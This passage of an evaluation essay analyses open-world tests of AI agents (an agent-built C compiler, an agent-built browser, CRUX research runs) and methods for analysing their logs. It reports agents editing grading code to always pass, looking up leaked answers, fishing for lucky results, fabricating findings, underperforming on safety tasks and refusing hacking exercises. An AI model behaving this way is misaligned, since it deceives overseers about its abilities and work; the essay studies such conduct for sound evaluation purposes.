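| Can they write a replacement for GCC? | The output is slow and the compiler misses many errors. | No, as Carlini himself says |
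| Can they do it without GCC's help? | GCC supplied part of the boot code and a reference during development. | Only partly |
| Can they invent new compiler techniques? | Lattner found only familiar ones. | This project gives no sign of it |

*Evaluating Claude C compiler* (2026) describes two reactions: some people saw a great feat of autonomous work, while others pointed out that compilers are a solved problem with endless examples online. Both reactions are fair. The second makes the compiler weaker evidence that agents can handle unfamiliar problems, but has little bearing on whether it shows they can carry out a long project.

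### Saying in advance what the test measures

Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the argument to ambiguity about which ability is being measured. They recommend that evaluators state that ability and what a success would imply. If people choose the ability after seeing the result, an enthusiast who cites the Linux kernel and a critic who cites "hello world" will both be right.

This criticism is a little hard on Carlini, who said he wanted to find out what models could just barely achieve. He also listed many of the compiler's faults, including its inefficient output. But he specified only a level of difficulty, and a reader still needs to know which ability the test was meant to measure.

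His original specification came closer to a construct. Measured against it, the compiler did well on Linux and on supporting several processors. It did badly on optimisation, producing identical programs whichever optimisation level the user chose, according to harshanu.space. It only partly met the requirement of having no dependencies. Starting Linux on x86 processors requires a piece of 16-bit code smaller than 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 kilobytes, so it hands this part to GCC.

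A more useful specification would have included thresholds. For example, Carlini could have said beforehand that the compiler should build ten named programs, and that none should run more than three times slower than the same program compiled by GCC without optimisation. People could still have complained about missing error checks, but they would have known that the run was not meant to test those.

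The browser built by Cursor, a coding company, had the same problem on a larger scale. In January 2026, Cursor's Wilson Lin coordinated hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents for a week. They produced FastRender, a browser with more than a million lines of code and its own rendering engine, the part that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost between $10,000 and $50,000 and say the browser could display simple websites but was far from production quality. One user reported that the code failed to build, with 32 errors.

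A million lines of code is a poor measure of ability, since a better programmer might have needed far fewer. The experiment was more informative about how to organise agents. When they all worked as equals, only two or three were effective, and Lin had to reorganise them into a hierarchy. Someone judging the browser as a product could ignore that finding, but it is one of the most important results if the experiment is meant to measure how well hundreds of agents can work together.

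### Borrowed answer keys

Carlini had no answer key for the finished compiler, but the agents could check much of their work against one. He says most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, they all got stuck on the same bugs and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler the rest. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it didn't, the agents could narrow the search, and each could work on a different bug.

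This was a clever way to keep 16 agents busy, but it required a working compiler to compare with, so the result is weaker evidence about projects that have no such reference. The method also helps explain why the compiler is good at what the tests cover but poor at much else.

Vinext, Cloudflare's reimplementation of Next.js, borrowed even more. Besides the existing tests, the agent could rely on Vite, an established tool for building websites, and one of its plugins. Cloudflare reported that vinext covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface, built websites 4.4 times faster and produced files 57% smaller. Kapoor and colleagues note that outside programmers later identified security limitations, which a coverage figure can't reveal because it counts features without testing whether they are safe to use. Vinext is good evidence that an agent can move a well-tested piece of software onto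 existing tools, but much weaker evidence that it could design such software.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* (2026) asks agents to reimplement large programs that already exist. The original program serves as the answer key, since an evaluator can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs. In the subtitle, Epoch AI describes the results as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take weeks. The test is less open-ended because it can only use programs that somebody has already written. Matching outputs also don't show whether the new code is readable or easy to maintain.

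### When the outcome hides what happened

Even a reliable test of the finished product can mislead, because the agent may have produced it in a way the evaluator wouldn't accept. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several testing organisations. Agents in hacking exercises found the answers in blog posts, and web agents went to the site that hosts the benchmark's data. Coding agents looked up later versions of the code they were supposed to fix. Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it would always report success.

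These cases show that agents can pass a test without the ability it is meant to measure, but not how often they do. Even a high rate of cheating wouldn't necessarily inflate scores, because some agents cheat and still fail. In one case, OpenAI's o3 looked for a solution that had leaked into a file's metadata but couldn't find it. Kirgis and colleagues therefore recommend first counting cheating separately in successful and failed runs.

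Finding an unexpected shortcut counts as an ability if the shortcut would also be available in practice, since a real attacker wouldn't care whether a method was in the spirit of the exercise. It doesn't count if the shortcut exists only because of the test, as with answers in a blog post or a grading script that the agent can edit. Cases in between depend on what the test is meant to measure. Carlini writes that Claude "simply cheats" when it hands the 16-bit code to GCC. That is a fair description if the aim was a compiler with no dependencies, but the shortcut doesn't matter to someone who only wants Linux to start.

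Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined the airline section of the customer-service benchmark *τ*-bench and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. In nine, the answer marked correct conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the share of tasks that models passed in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models.

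Given the two percentages, the models averaged only about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, as one would expect if those tasks were nearly impossible. But the researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. They were much less likely to find faults that made a task too easy, so 40.0% could be somewhat too high.

The logs also showed that, although GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, the simulated customers were roughly four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy, for instance by giving a refund it shouldn't have.

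### How to analyse a log

Reading a log without a plan can turn up interesting anecdotes, but they are hard to interpret. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure and illustrates it with agents that did unexpectedly badly on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises.

1. **Define the purpose.** The researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the evaluation.
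2. **Prepare the logs.** They removed incomplete runs and put the rest into a searchable database.
3. **Explore.** They read some of the low-scoring logs and saw agents decline steps as too dangerous or stop halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few more cases but missed refusals in other words.
4. **Refine the question.** The general worry about the evaluation became a question about refusals, with a list of signs to look for.
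5. **Build a scanner.** A scanner is any automatic method of finding a pattern in logs. Theirs was an AI model that read each log in full and chose one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) or outright refusal.
6. **Validate the scanner.** They compared its labels with a person's.
7. **Use the results.** They could now count refusals for each model, or rerun the tasks that a model had refused.

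The fifth step needs careful setup and checking. Dubois and colleagues found that the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of classifying it, until they made its instructions clearer. AI readers also sometimes report things that aren't in the log. Making them cite the relevant passage reduces this and lets a person check the claim quickly. Somebody also has to read a sample of the logs that the scanner *didn't* flag to find out what it missed.

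The information a scanner needs depends on the question. A program can find every "command not found" message without a description of the task. But to decide whether an agent cheated, a reader needs the agent's full instructions, since the same action can be forbidden in one test and allowed in another.

### How accurate the AI readers are

In the refusal example, the scanner agreed with the human labels on 99.0% of 400 samples, or all but about four. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, it had an F1 score of 0.998. (F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases that the scanner finds, and 1 is perfect.)

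These are excellent results for a fairly easy question. Dubois and colleagues considered refusals objective enough for one researcher to label, whereas judging the quality of an argument would need several people, who would often disagree. After looking at the scanner's mistakes, they rewrote the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. They report that this helped but give no new accuracy figure. A proper check of the new definition would need logs that hadn't influenced it. They name both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 as the reader, so it is unclear which model the figures are for.

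When a behaviour is rare, even a scanner with 99% accuracy can produce mostly false flags. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of which are dishonest, and a scanner classifies 99% of both honest and dishonest actions correctly. It will probably find all ten, but it will also flag about 100 honest actions, so only about one flag in eleven will be right. That is fine if a person then checks the roughly 110 flagged actions, but reporting the scanner's count without that check would overstate the number of dishonest actions about elevenfold.

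Kirgis and colleagues argue that the standard of proof depends on the claim. To show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, an evaluator needs only a few confirmed cases, and the main danger is missing them. False alarms also matter when the evaluator wants to know how strongly some behaviour affects success.

There is less evidence for the long logs that open-world evaluations produce. *Transect*, software by Pilditch and colleagues, places an AI reader's labels on a timeline next to recorded events such as messages from the operator. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrated it on the run from CRUX's second study by having Claude Opus 4.7 label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of the outputs.

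That figure measures consistency, not accuracy. A model that misapplies a category the same way every time will still show perfect agreement. Pilditch and colleagues say this clearly, and they did not compare the labels with human ones, so the error rate is unknown. The agent in the log also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, so the model was labelling its own work. Dubois and colleagues warn that AI graders sometimes favour their own outputs. This is probably less of a problem for naming an activity than for judging its quality, but labelling the log with another company's model would have been a sensible check.

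The uncertainty affects the most striking result, that only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". The agent may have rarely come up with ideas, or the model that labelled the outputs may have missed ideas that appeared in the middle of other work, because it could give each output only one label. The agent also spent about 22,000 tokens developing solutions and 7.8 million reviewing its own paper. These counts are consistent with the labels but don't independently confirm them, because the same model decided which tokens belonged to which activity. A person could settle much of this by reading a random sample of the outputs that received other labels.

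### Three objections to log analysis

The first objection is that searches and AI readers may miss something important, and nobody can check by reading the whole log. Carlini's agents generated 140 million tokens. At about 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need 7,000 hours to read them, or about three and a half years of full-time work. Kapoor and colleagues concede that the logs of their App Store run may still contain notable behaviour they haven't found.

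Their answer is to publish the logs so that other people can check them too. The response to the C compiler suggests that this can work. Anthropic released the code and its full history, and within about two weeks outsiders had found the search-path fault, the missing error checks and the very slow query. But people could find those faults by running the compiler, whereas finding a dishonest step in a log takes more patience. A log may also contain passwords or personal data that the evaluators have to remove before publishing it.

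A second worry is that analysts find what they look for. They choose the AI reader, the categories, the length of each passage and the runs to examine, and even reasonable choices can skew the result. Default settings can skew it too. Unless the user specifies an attempt, *Transect* analyses the earliest successful one, which is convenient for studying success but would give a biased picture of how an agent usually behaves.

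Fixing the questions and categories in advance removes some of this freedom. Evaluators can develop the categories on logs from the dry runs, then apply them unchanged to the run that counts. Pilditch and colleagues also provide a way to replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If the labels assigned to the logs change a lot after this replacement, the reader may have been reacting to a word such as "debugging" instead of applying the definition. However, categories fixed in advance can miss surprises, which are some of the best findings. For example, nobody would have planned a category for inventing phone numbers. A reasonable compromise is to report planned and unplanned findings separately and treat the unplanned ones as leads to check in another run.

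The third objection is that visible reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reached its answer. Evaluators can put more weight on what the agent did, such as the files it opened and the commands it ran, than on the reasons it gave.

A second team can help with both missed findings and biased choices, especially if it starts from the raw logs and doesn't know what the first team concluded. Something close to this happened by accident with *τ*-bench, when Kirgis and colleagues finished analyzing the airline tasks and then discovered that another group had already found many of the same faults. This overlap makes it much less likely that the faults came from one team's method. A second analysis is also fairly cheap, since an AI reads a finished log only a few times, while a new run requires paying for all the work again.

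## What a failed run shows

An agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so, but a failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the model, the scaffold, the budget, the instructions or the person who judged the work. The doubts that Kapoor and colleagues raise about low benchmark scores therefore also apply when an agent fails one of their own tests.

In the second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents' two papers were rejected. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate reliably, so the study's value depends on how well the researchers can explain why the agents failed.

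### Why the original authors did the judging

Many forecasts of explosive AI progress assume that agents will soon do AI research by themselves. The CRUX team distrusts both of the methods researchers usually use to test this assumption.

One way to test whether AI can do research is to set a task with an automatic score, such as making a small model train faster. The score is objective and easy to obtain, but it doesn't measure whether the AI can choose which hypotheses to test or notice that a whole approach has failed. Another way is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers who wrote them. The company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But conference reviewers are overstretched and often lack expertise in a paper's topic. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading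 machine learning conference, had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and the results imply that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the acceptances.

The judges in a shadow evaluation, by contrast, have spent months working on the exact question. They write it out for the agent, without hinting at promising approaches, and help set the budget.

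### The two questions

Both original papers were submissions to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper, co-written by David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, asks whether researchers can break a language model's personality down into traits, then measure and control them by changing the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The agent had to find a method, show whether the traits are independent, and test whether they affect a behaviour it hadn't trained for.

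The TabPFN paper, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and others, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as clinical records. These models lose accuracy without any warning when new data differ from the examples they rely on. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped and stay off when the data changed harmlessly, all without access to the correct answers. The agent also had to explain why its method works better on this type of model than on others.

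Both runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, separate credit for experiments on rented GPUs, and access to the open web. It could check its spending and the clock at any time, start subagents, and send drafts to a reviewing subagent and three outside AI reviewing tools. The researchers set a five-day deadline and later added a sixth day.

### The reviews

Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, a "strong reject". The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent tried don't work, but objected to generalizing from them. The agent also proposed a simpler alarm based on the model's predictions, which Nguyen considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5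 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on synthetic data but only 0.60 on real data.

Africa gave the Personas paper 2 out of 6, a "reject". The agent had picked five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) without a principled reason, and measured them mainly by counting typical words. A model trained on cheerful text will use cheerful words, so this measure can exaggerate how much control the method gives. By the paper's own account, changing the weights was also no better than an existing method, steering the model's internal activity, when both had the same capacity.

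Both reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all their technical problems. When four rented machines kept crashing during the TabPFN run, for example, the agent traced the fault to a missing system folder. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

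### Five failures in the logs

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the team spent more than a hundred hours analysing the logs and identified five failures that recurred in both runs. The last column of the table gives another possible cause, or an easy remedy, for each.

| Failure | Example | What else might explain or fix it |
| --- | --- | --- |
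| Poor judgement about what a good paper needs | The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. | A short deadline encourages small experiments. |
| Uncreative responses to criticism | In fifteen rounds of revision, the reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims. | The AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones. |
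| Failure to start over | The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never revised its approach afterwards. | The instructions required a paper and gave no option to abstain. |
| Poor use of time and money | The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents spent less than half of the $3,000. | A simple program could restart an agent that stops early. |
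| Forgotten instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and only one agent used its paid review. | OpenClaw kept losing part of the agents' working context. |

Africa and Nguyen received honest accounts of weak research, which makes the failure easier to diagnose than if invented results had hidden it. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught all five before the final draft. The Personas agent also ran a fair comparison that overturned its own main claim.

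### Was it the model or the scaffold?

A reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay objected that planning, budgeting and deciding when work is good enough seem to depend on the scaffold as much as on the model. Cong Lu, who co-created the AI Scientist, made a similar criticism in a *Nature* news story, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026). He thought the researchers had given the agent too few guardrails and that a more restrictive scaffold, like his own, could easily have solved some of its problems. Lu has a stake in that view, but also more experience than most people in building such scaffolds. Kapoor replied that the team had tried to give the AI a fair chance and had even extended the deadline.

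The study contains some direct evidence for Lu's side. In an early pilot, GPT-5.3 Codex could not use OpenClaw effectively, so the researchers switched models. If they had stopped there, they would have recorded a failure caused more by a poor match between model and scaffold than by a lack of research ability. In two dry runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 wrote much worse papers than in the main runs, which shows that elicitation mattered too.

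OpenClaw also had a bug that crashed sessions with Anthropic's reasoning models. The researchers' fix restarted the session and pointed the agent back to its files, but the agent lost some context. There were 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run. The researchers doubt that the restarts made much difference, because the two papers were about equally bad. That is a weak argument, since the runs were on different questions and the one with more restarts got the lower score. The restarts may well have contributed to the forgotten instructions, but they are a less plausible explanation for the hand-picked data.

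A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, at the "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents. Whenever the agent stopped with money and time left, a program sent it a fresh review and restarted it. The agent again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new, although this time it found and used a real-world dataset. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, with only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper.

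This makes it unlikely that the OpenClaw bug, or a quirk of Claude, caused the whole failure. But the researchers changed the model and the scaffold together, tested only one question, and kept nearly all the instructions the same, so a fault in the instructions would have affected both setups. They also report no review scores for this run. Lu's proposal of a tightly controlled scaffold remains untested. The researchers did ask Claude Fable 5 to improve their scaffold after the pilots, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and didn't fix the underlying problems.

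If a scaffold like Lu's controlled when an agent had to start over, the scaffold's designers would deserve some of the credit if the agent succeeded. That doesn't have to matter to someone who only wants to know whether AI companies can automate research, because a company can copy a good scaffold as easily as it can copy a model.

A lack of money probably doesn't explain why the two main runs failed, since the agents left more than half of it unspent. A lack of time is a more plausible explanation. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU hours, although each agent had to answer only one question from the original paper. The researchers think more time would have produced longer papers with the same faults, which may be true, but they didn't test it.

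### Were the judges fair?

The lack of blinding could have hurt the agents, especially if Africa and Nguyen preferred their own answers. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports that 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers and favoured those that resembled their own ideas. In the CRUX study, this bias could have helped the agents' first hypotheses, which the reviewers recognised and liked, and hurt the final papers, which had moved away from those hypotheses.

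Africa's review contains a hint of this. In an aside that he said he wouldn't include in a real review, he wrote that "this paper basically misses the point of our paper". The agent had never seen his paper, so it could hardly be expected to make the same point, and a good answer to the question might have made a different one.

The judges weren't independent of the evaluators either. Africa and Nguyen co-authored the study, and Stephan Rabanser, a member of CRUX's core team, co-authored the original TabPFN paper.

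Bias still seems an unlikely explanation for the rejections. Both papers broke the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them before review. The reviewing subagent, which had no solution of its own to defend, also called the Personas traits "hand-picked" and noted that the TabPFN experiments could not rule out that some signal would work. However, one of the outside AI tools recommended accepting early drafts, and the researchers, who never tested the harsher AI reviewers on a good paper, concede that those reviewers might have rejected any paper. The human scores also lack a comparison, because nobody asked Africa or Nguyen to review a paper that a person had written under the same conditions.

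### Evaluators with a known position

Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to happen soon. A failed run suits that position, and the researchers had plenty of freedom in choosing the questions, building the scaffold and interpreting the logs. They acknowledge this in a section on their potential biases.

The researchers recruited co-authors with other views and surveyed twelve collaborators before sharing any results. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that an agent would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, with answers ranging from 10% or less to 95%. Three said a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to reach even a moderate standard, eight said maybe and one said no.

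The co-authors still disagree about what went wrong. Some see a lack of creativity, while others see epistemic lock-in, in which an agent gets stuck on an early conclusion. Predicting the next result depends partly on which explanation is right. Lock-in might be fixed simply by handing the problem to a fresh subagent, which the agents could have done but rarely did. A lack of creativity would probably require a better model.

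The researchers also published the reviews, survey answers and logs so that others can check their interpretation. As of August, the release lacked the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the TabPFN question because the original TabPFN paper was not yet public.

For future studies, Kapoor and Narayanan want adversarial collaborators in the core team. In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect different results design a test together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. This is better than disclosure, which tells readers that a bias may exist but not how large it is. In this case, a collaborator who expected the agents to succeed could have built the scaffold. If the agents had still failed, the under-elicitation objection would have been much weaker.

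### Research tasks with a clear score

Agents have done much better at research when a program can score the result. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly changes the code that trains a small language model and checks each change against a fixed measure, such as training loss. In April, Anthropic described its automated weak-to-strong researcher, in which several agents worked in parallel on ways to train a stronger model using only a weaker model's supervision. This setup is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the trained model's performance, and Anthropic reported that the agents did better than humans in a limited comparison.

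With a fixed score, an agent needs much less of the judgement that the CRUX agents lacked. An agent in Karpathy's loop can try an idea, see that the score got worse and drop it. When an experiment gave disappointing results, the TabPFN agent had to work out whether the hypothesis was wrong or the experiment was just too small, and it repeatedly blamed the hypothesis.

Agents could therefore still speed up AI research, despite the CRUX result. How much depends on how much of the work has a clear score. If agents made half of all research work a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go only about twice as fast (1 / (0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 1.98), because the other half would take as long as before. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rapid gains on narrow goals such as efficiency, but no explosive progress from these alone. Their two case studies don't test this forecast.

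### What later models have done

CRUX planned follow-ups with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but had apparently published none by early December 2026. The closest thing to a repeat is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). In it, an agent has to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The agent chooses its own approach, but the final result is scored and can be compared with the human paper.

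GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human paper's gain, but it also slowed training, and at equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better number, and in its log Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The CRUX agents didn't do this, perhaps because they had no single number to inflate.

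Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the human paper in training, and in a separate experiment gave Fable 5 the paper's full text. None of them matched the original result. This complicates the CRUX team's conclusion that agents can do the engineering but lack judgement, since these agents had the idea and still couldn't make full use of it. However, the CRUX researchers say that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its failures.

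*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) applies a similar idea to the natural sciences on a larger scale. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished direction for follow-up research and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. With so many agents and topics, the failures are much harder to blame on one scaffold or one unsympathetic reviewer.

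Other results are more favourable to the agents. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents now complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, though they fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. If that holds more widely, agents are improving faster at designing studies than at choosing what to study.

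In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. It doesn't contradict the CRUX result, because an agent can lead many supervised pieces of research and still fail to complete a whole project alone. But the rapid increase suggests that a failure from the summer may soon be out of date.

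Mathematics shows most clearly why one failure is weak evidence of what a model can't do. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. An evaluator who had picked one of those problems at random would most likely have seen the model fail, and might have concluded that AI couldn't do original mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and Kahn (2026) says in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that it unsettled many people in the industry. These results make it hard to keep describing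 such systems as simply uncreative, although a proof, unlike a research paper on personas, is either right or wrong.

### How to make a failure more informative

To separate the model's faults from the scaffold's, evaluators need to run the same model in two scaffolds and two models in the same scaffold. There is already some evidence that the failures aren't peculiar to one setup. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, built on older models with a different scaffold, that failed at three of four research ideas. Its list of recurring problems also includes lost context and poor scientific taste. But both teams designed their own scaffolds, and a failure would be stronger evidence if someone who expected success had built the scaffold.

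Unspent budgets also need an explanation. According to a note on the PostTrainBench leaderboard, somebody manually prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. A program can do that, so an evaluator who accepts an early stop is measuring persistence along with research ability. The Codex run shows the opposite problem, which evaluators could address by reserving part of the budget for later stages. If the paper is still poor after both changes, a lack of money or persistence is no longer a good explanation. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, notes that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks.

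A human baseline would probably be the most useful addition. Evaluators could give researchers who know the field, but not the unpublished paper, the same question and the same six days. The judges would then review the human and AI papers together, without being told which were which. This would take about a week of a researcher's time per question. If the human papers also scored 1 or 2 out of 6, the CRUX task would be too hard to show anything about agents in particular. If they scored 4, the agents' failure would look much more like a lack of ability. The maintainer study of SWE-bench Verified needed a baseline for the same reason, since its maintainers rejected many human fixes too.

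Even a well-controlled failure is evidence only about the models tested, so evaluators have to repeat the test as new models appear. They can't simply reuse the questions, because the Personas paper is now public and future models may learn its answer in training, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did with the paper behind InnovationEval. But if a new model succeeds at a new question, the question may just have been easier, so evaluators would also have to run an older model, such as Opus 4.8, on it.

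## Whether the early warnings have come true

Kapoor and colleagues want open-world evaluations to give institutions time to prepare for what agents will soon be able to do. The oldest tests in their survey date from early 2025, long enough ago to ask whether the abilities they demonstrated have since spread and whether the tests helped anyone prepare earlier.

### How to score a warning

A statement that agents might soon do something is almost impossible to prove wrong. To check it, a reader needs to know six things:

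- when the demonstration took place
- what the evaluators forecast, and by when
- when the ability came into widespread use
- the resulting lead time
- whether a benchmark or controlled test had given the same signal earlier
- whether anyone acted on the warning

A warning was right if the ability spread after the demonstration and before the deadline. It was a false alarm if the ability had not spread by the deadline. If an ability spread without an earlier demonstration, the evaluators missed it. If many people were already using the ability when the test took place, the test recorded a change that had already begun.

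The evaluators in the cases below gave no deadline more precise than "soon" or "the next few months", so strictly speaking none of their warnings could ever count as a false alarm. With that allowance, the cases look like this:

| Case | Demonstration | Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Earlier signal | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App stores | April 2026 | Agents may soon submit thousands of apps | New apps had doubled, but the surge began before the test | Public counts of new apps | Apple tightened its rules, perhaps for other reasons |
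| Finding software flaws | March 2026 | Many more AI-found flaws within months | Recorded flaws had more than doubled | A nearly solved benchmark in late 2025 | Mozilla fixed the flaws |
| Exploiting software flaws | March 2026 | Models will soon be good at this too | A new model was, one month later | None before the test itself | Anthropic restricted the new model |
| Running a shop | June 2025 | AI middle managers are plausible | Experiments had continued, with better results | Simulated shops | More experiments |
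| Playing *Pokémon* | February 2025 | None | Another model finished a sister game in May 2025 | None needed | None needed |

### App stores

In their April essay, Kapoor and colleagues warned that agents might soon submit thousands of apps to app stores autonomously. They had told Apple in March about their experiment.

The number of new apps did rise sharply. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that there were about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier and nearly as many as in all of 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*). Apple's reviewers also became busier. In early April, Apple said they had been handling more than 200,000 submissions a week, including updates to existing apps. By October the average was 378,000, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down* (2026).

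However, much of this growth came before the warning. 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*, from early April, reports that the market had shrunk for years before growing by 30% in 2025 and by 84% in the first quarter of 2026. If the new apps in the first half of 2025 were split evenly between the two quarters, the first quarter of 2026 had about 118,000 more new apps than a year earlier, and the second had about 162,000 more. On that assumption, roughly 40% of the half-year's increase had happened by the time Kapoor and colleagues published their essay. Someone who extended the trend in the public figures would have predicted most of the rest.

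Kapoor and colleagues noted that the number of apps was rising, but added in a footnote to the May paper that publication rates were still well below their 2016 peak. The rate soon passed that peak, which the 9to5Mac figures imply was about 850,000 new apps a year. In the first half of 2026, new apps appeared at an annual rate of 1.1 million.

Reviews had also begun to slow before the warning. *Mac App Store Review Times Increasing* (2 March 2026) quotes a developer, Spencer Dailey, whose reviews were taking three to five times as long as they used to. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* reported waits of up to 30 days in early April. Apple denied that reviews were getting slower and said they took 1.5 days on average. It gave the same average in October, when several game developers told Mobilegamer.biz they were waiting weeks.

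Both sides could be right, because the average covers all submissions, and Apple says it prioritizes updates and that some new apps take longer. If nine submissions in ten took half a day and the tenth took ten and a half days, the average would still be 1.5 days.

Apple changed its rules twice after the warning. Its old spam rule told developers not to add to crowded categories. In June, Apple replaced it with a longer one, which MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) prints in full. Apple can now remove apps in certain crowded categories, such as simple timers and wallpaper, if their developers don't improve them or they attract no customers. In the autumn, it clarified its ban on apps that hide features during review and reveal them after approval. In the same notice, Apple says it closed more than 193,000 developer accounts for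 fraud and abuse the year before. Apple told Mobilegamer.biz that it had expanded automation, strengthened abuse detection and added safeguards against repeated submissions of the same faulty app.

These are sensible defences against the kind of spam Kapoor and colleagues had in mind. But Apple was already struggling with a flood of apps and had been blocking some AI app-building tools before April, so it had plenty of reasons to act without the experiment. Apple didn't mention the experiment in either the June rule or the autumn notice.

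It also isn't clear that the predicted spam has arrived. TechSpot (2026) attributes the surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience who use AI tools to build apps, whereas the experiment demonstrated an agent that builds and submits apps by itself. Counts of new apps don't distinguish between the two. *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by only 2% in the first half of the year, so most of the extra apps found few users. That would be true whether they were spam or hobby projects.

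The experiment therefore came too late to warn Apple about AI-made apps in general. It is still unclear whether its warning about apps that agents submit on their own has come true, and only Apple is in a good position to find out.

### Software flaws

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known security flaws. Anthropic then built a harder test from old Firefox flaws, and the next model, Opus 4.6, reproduced a high percentage of those too. But those flaws might have been in its training data, so the researchers had it look for new ones in the current version of Firefox.

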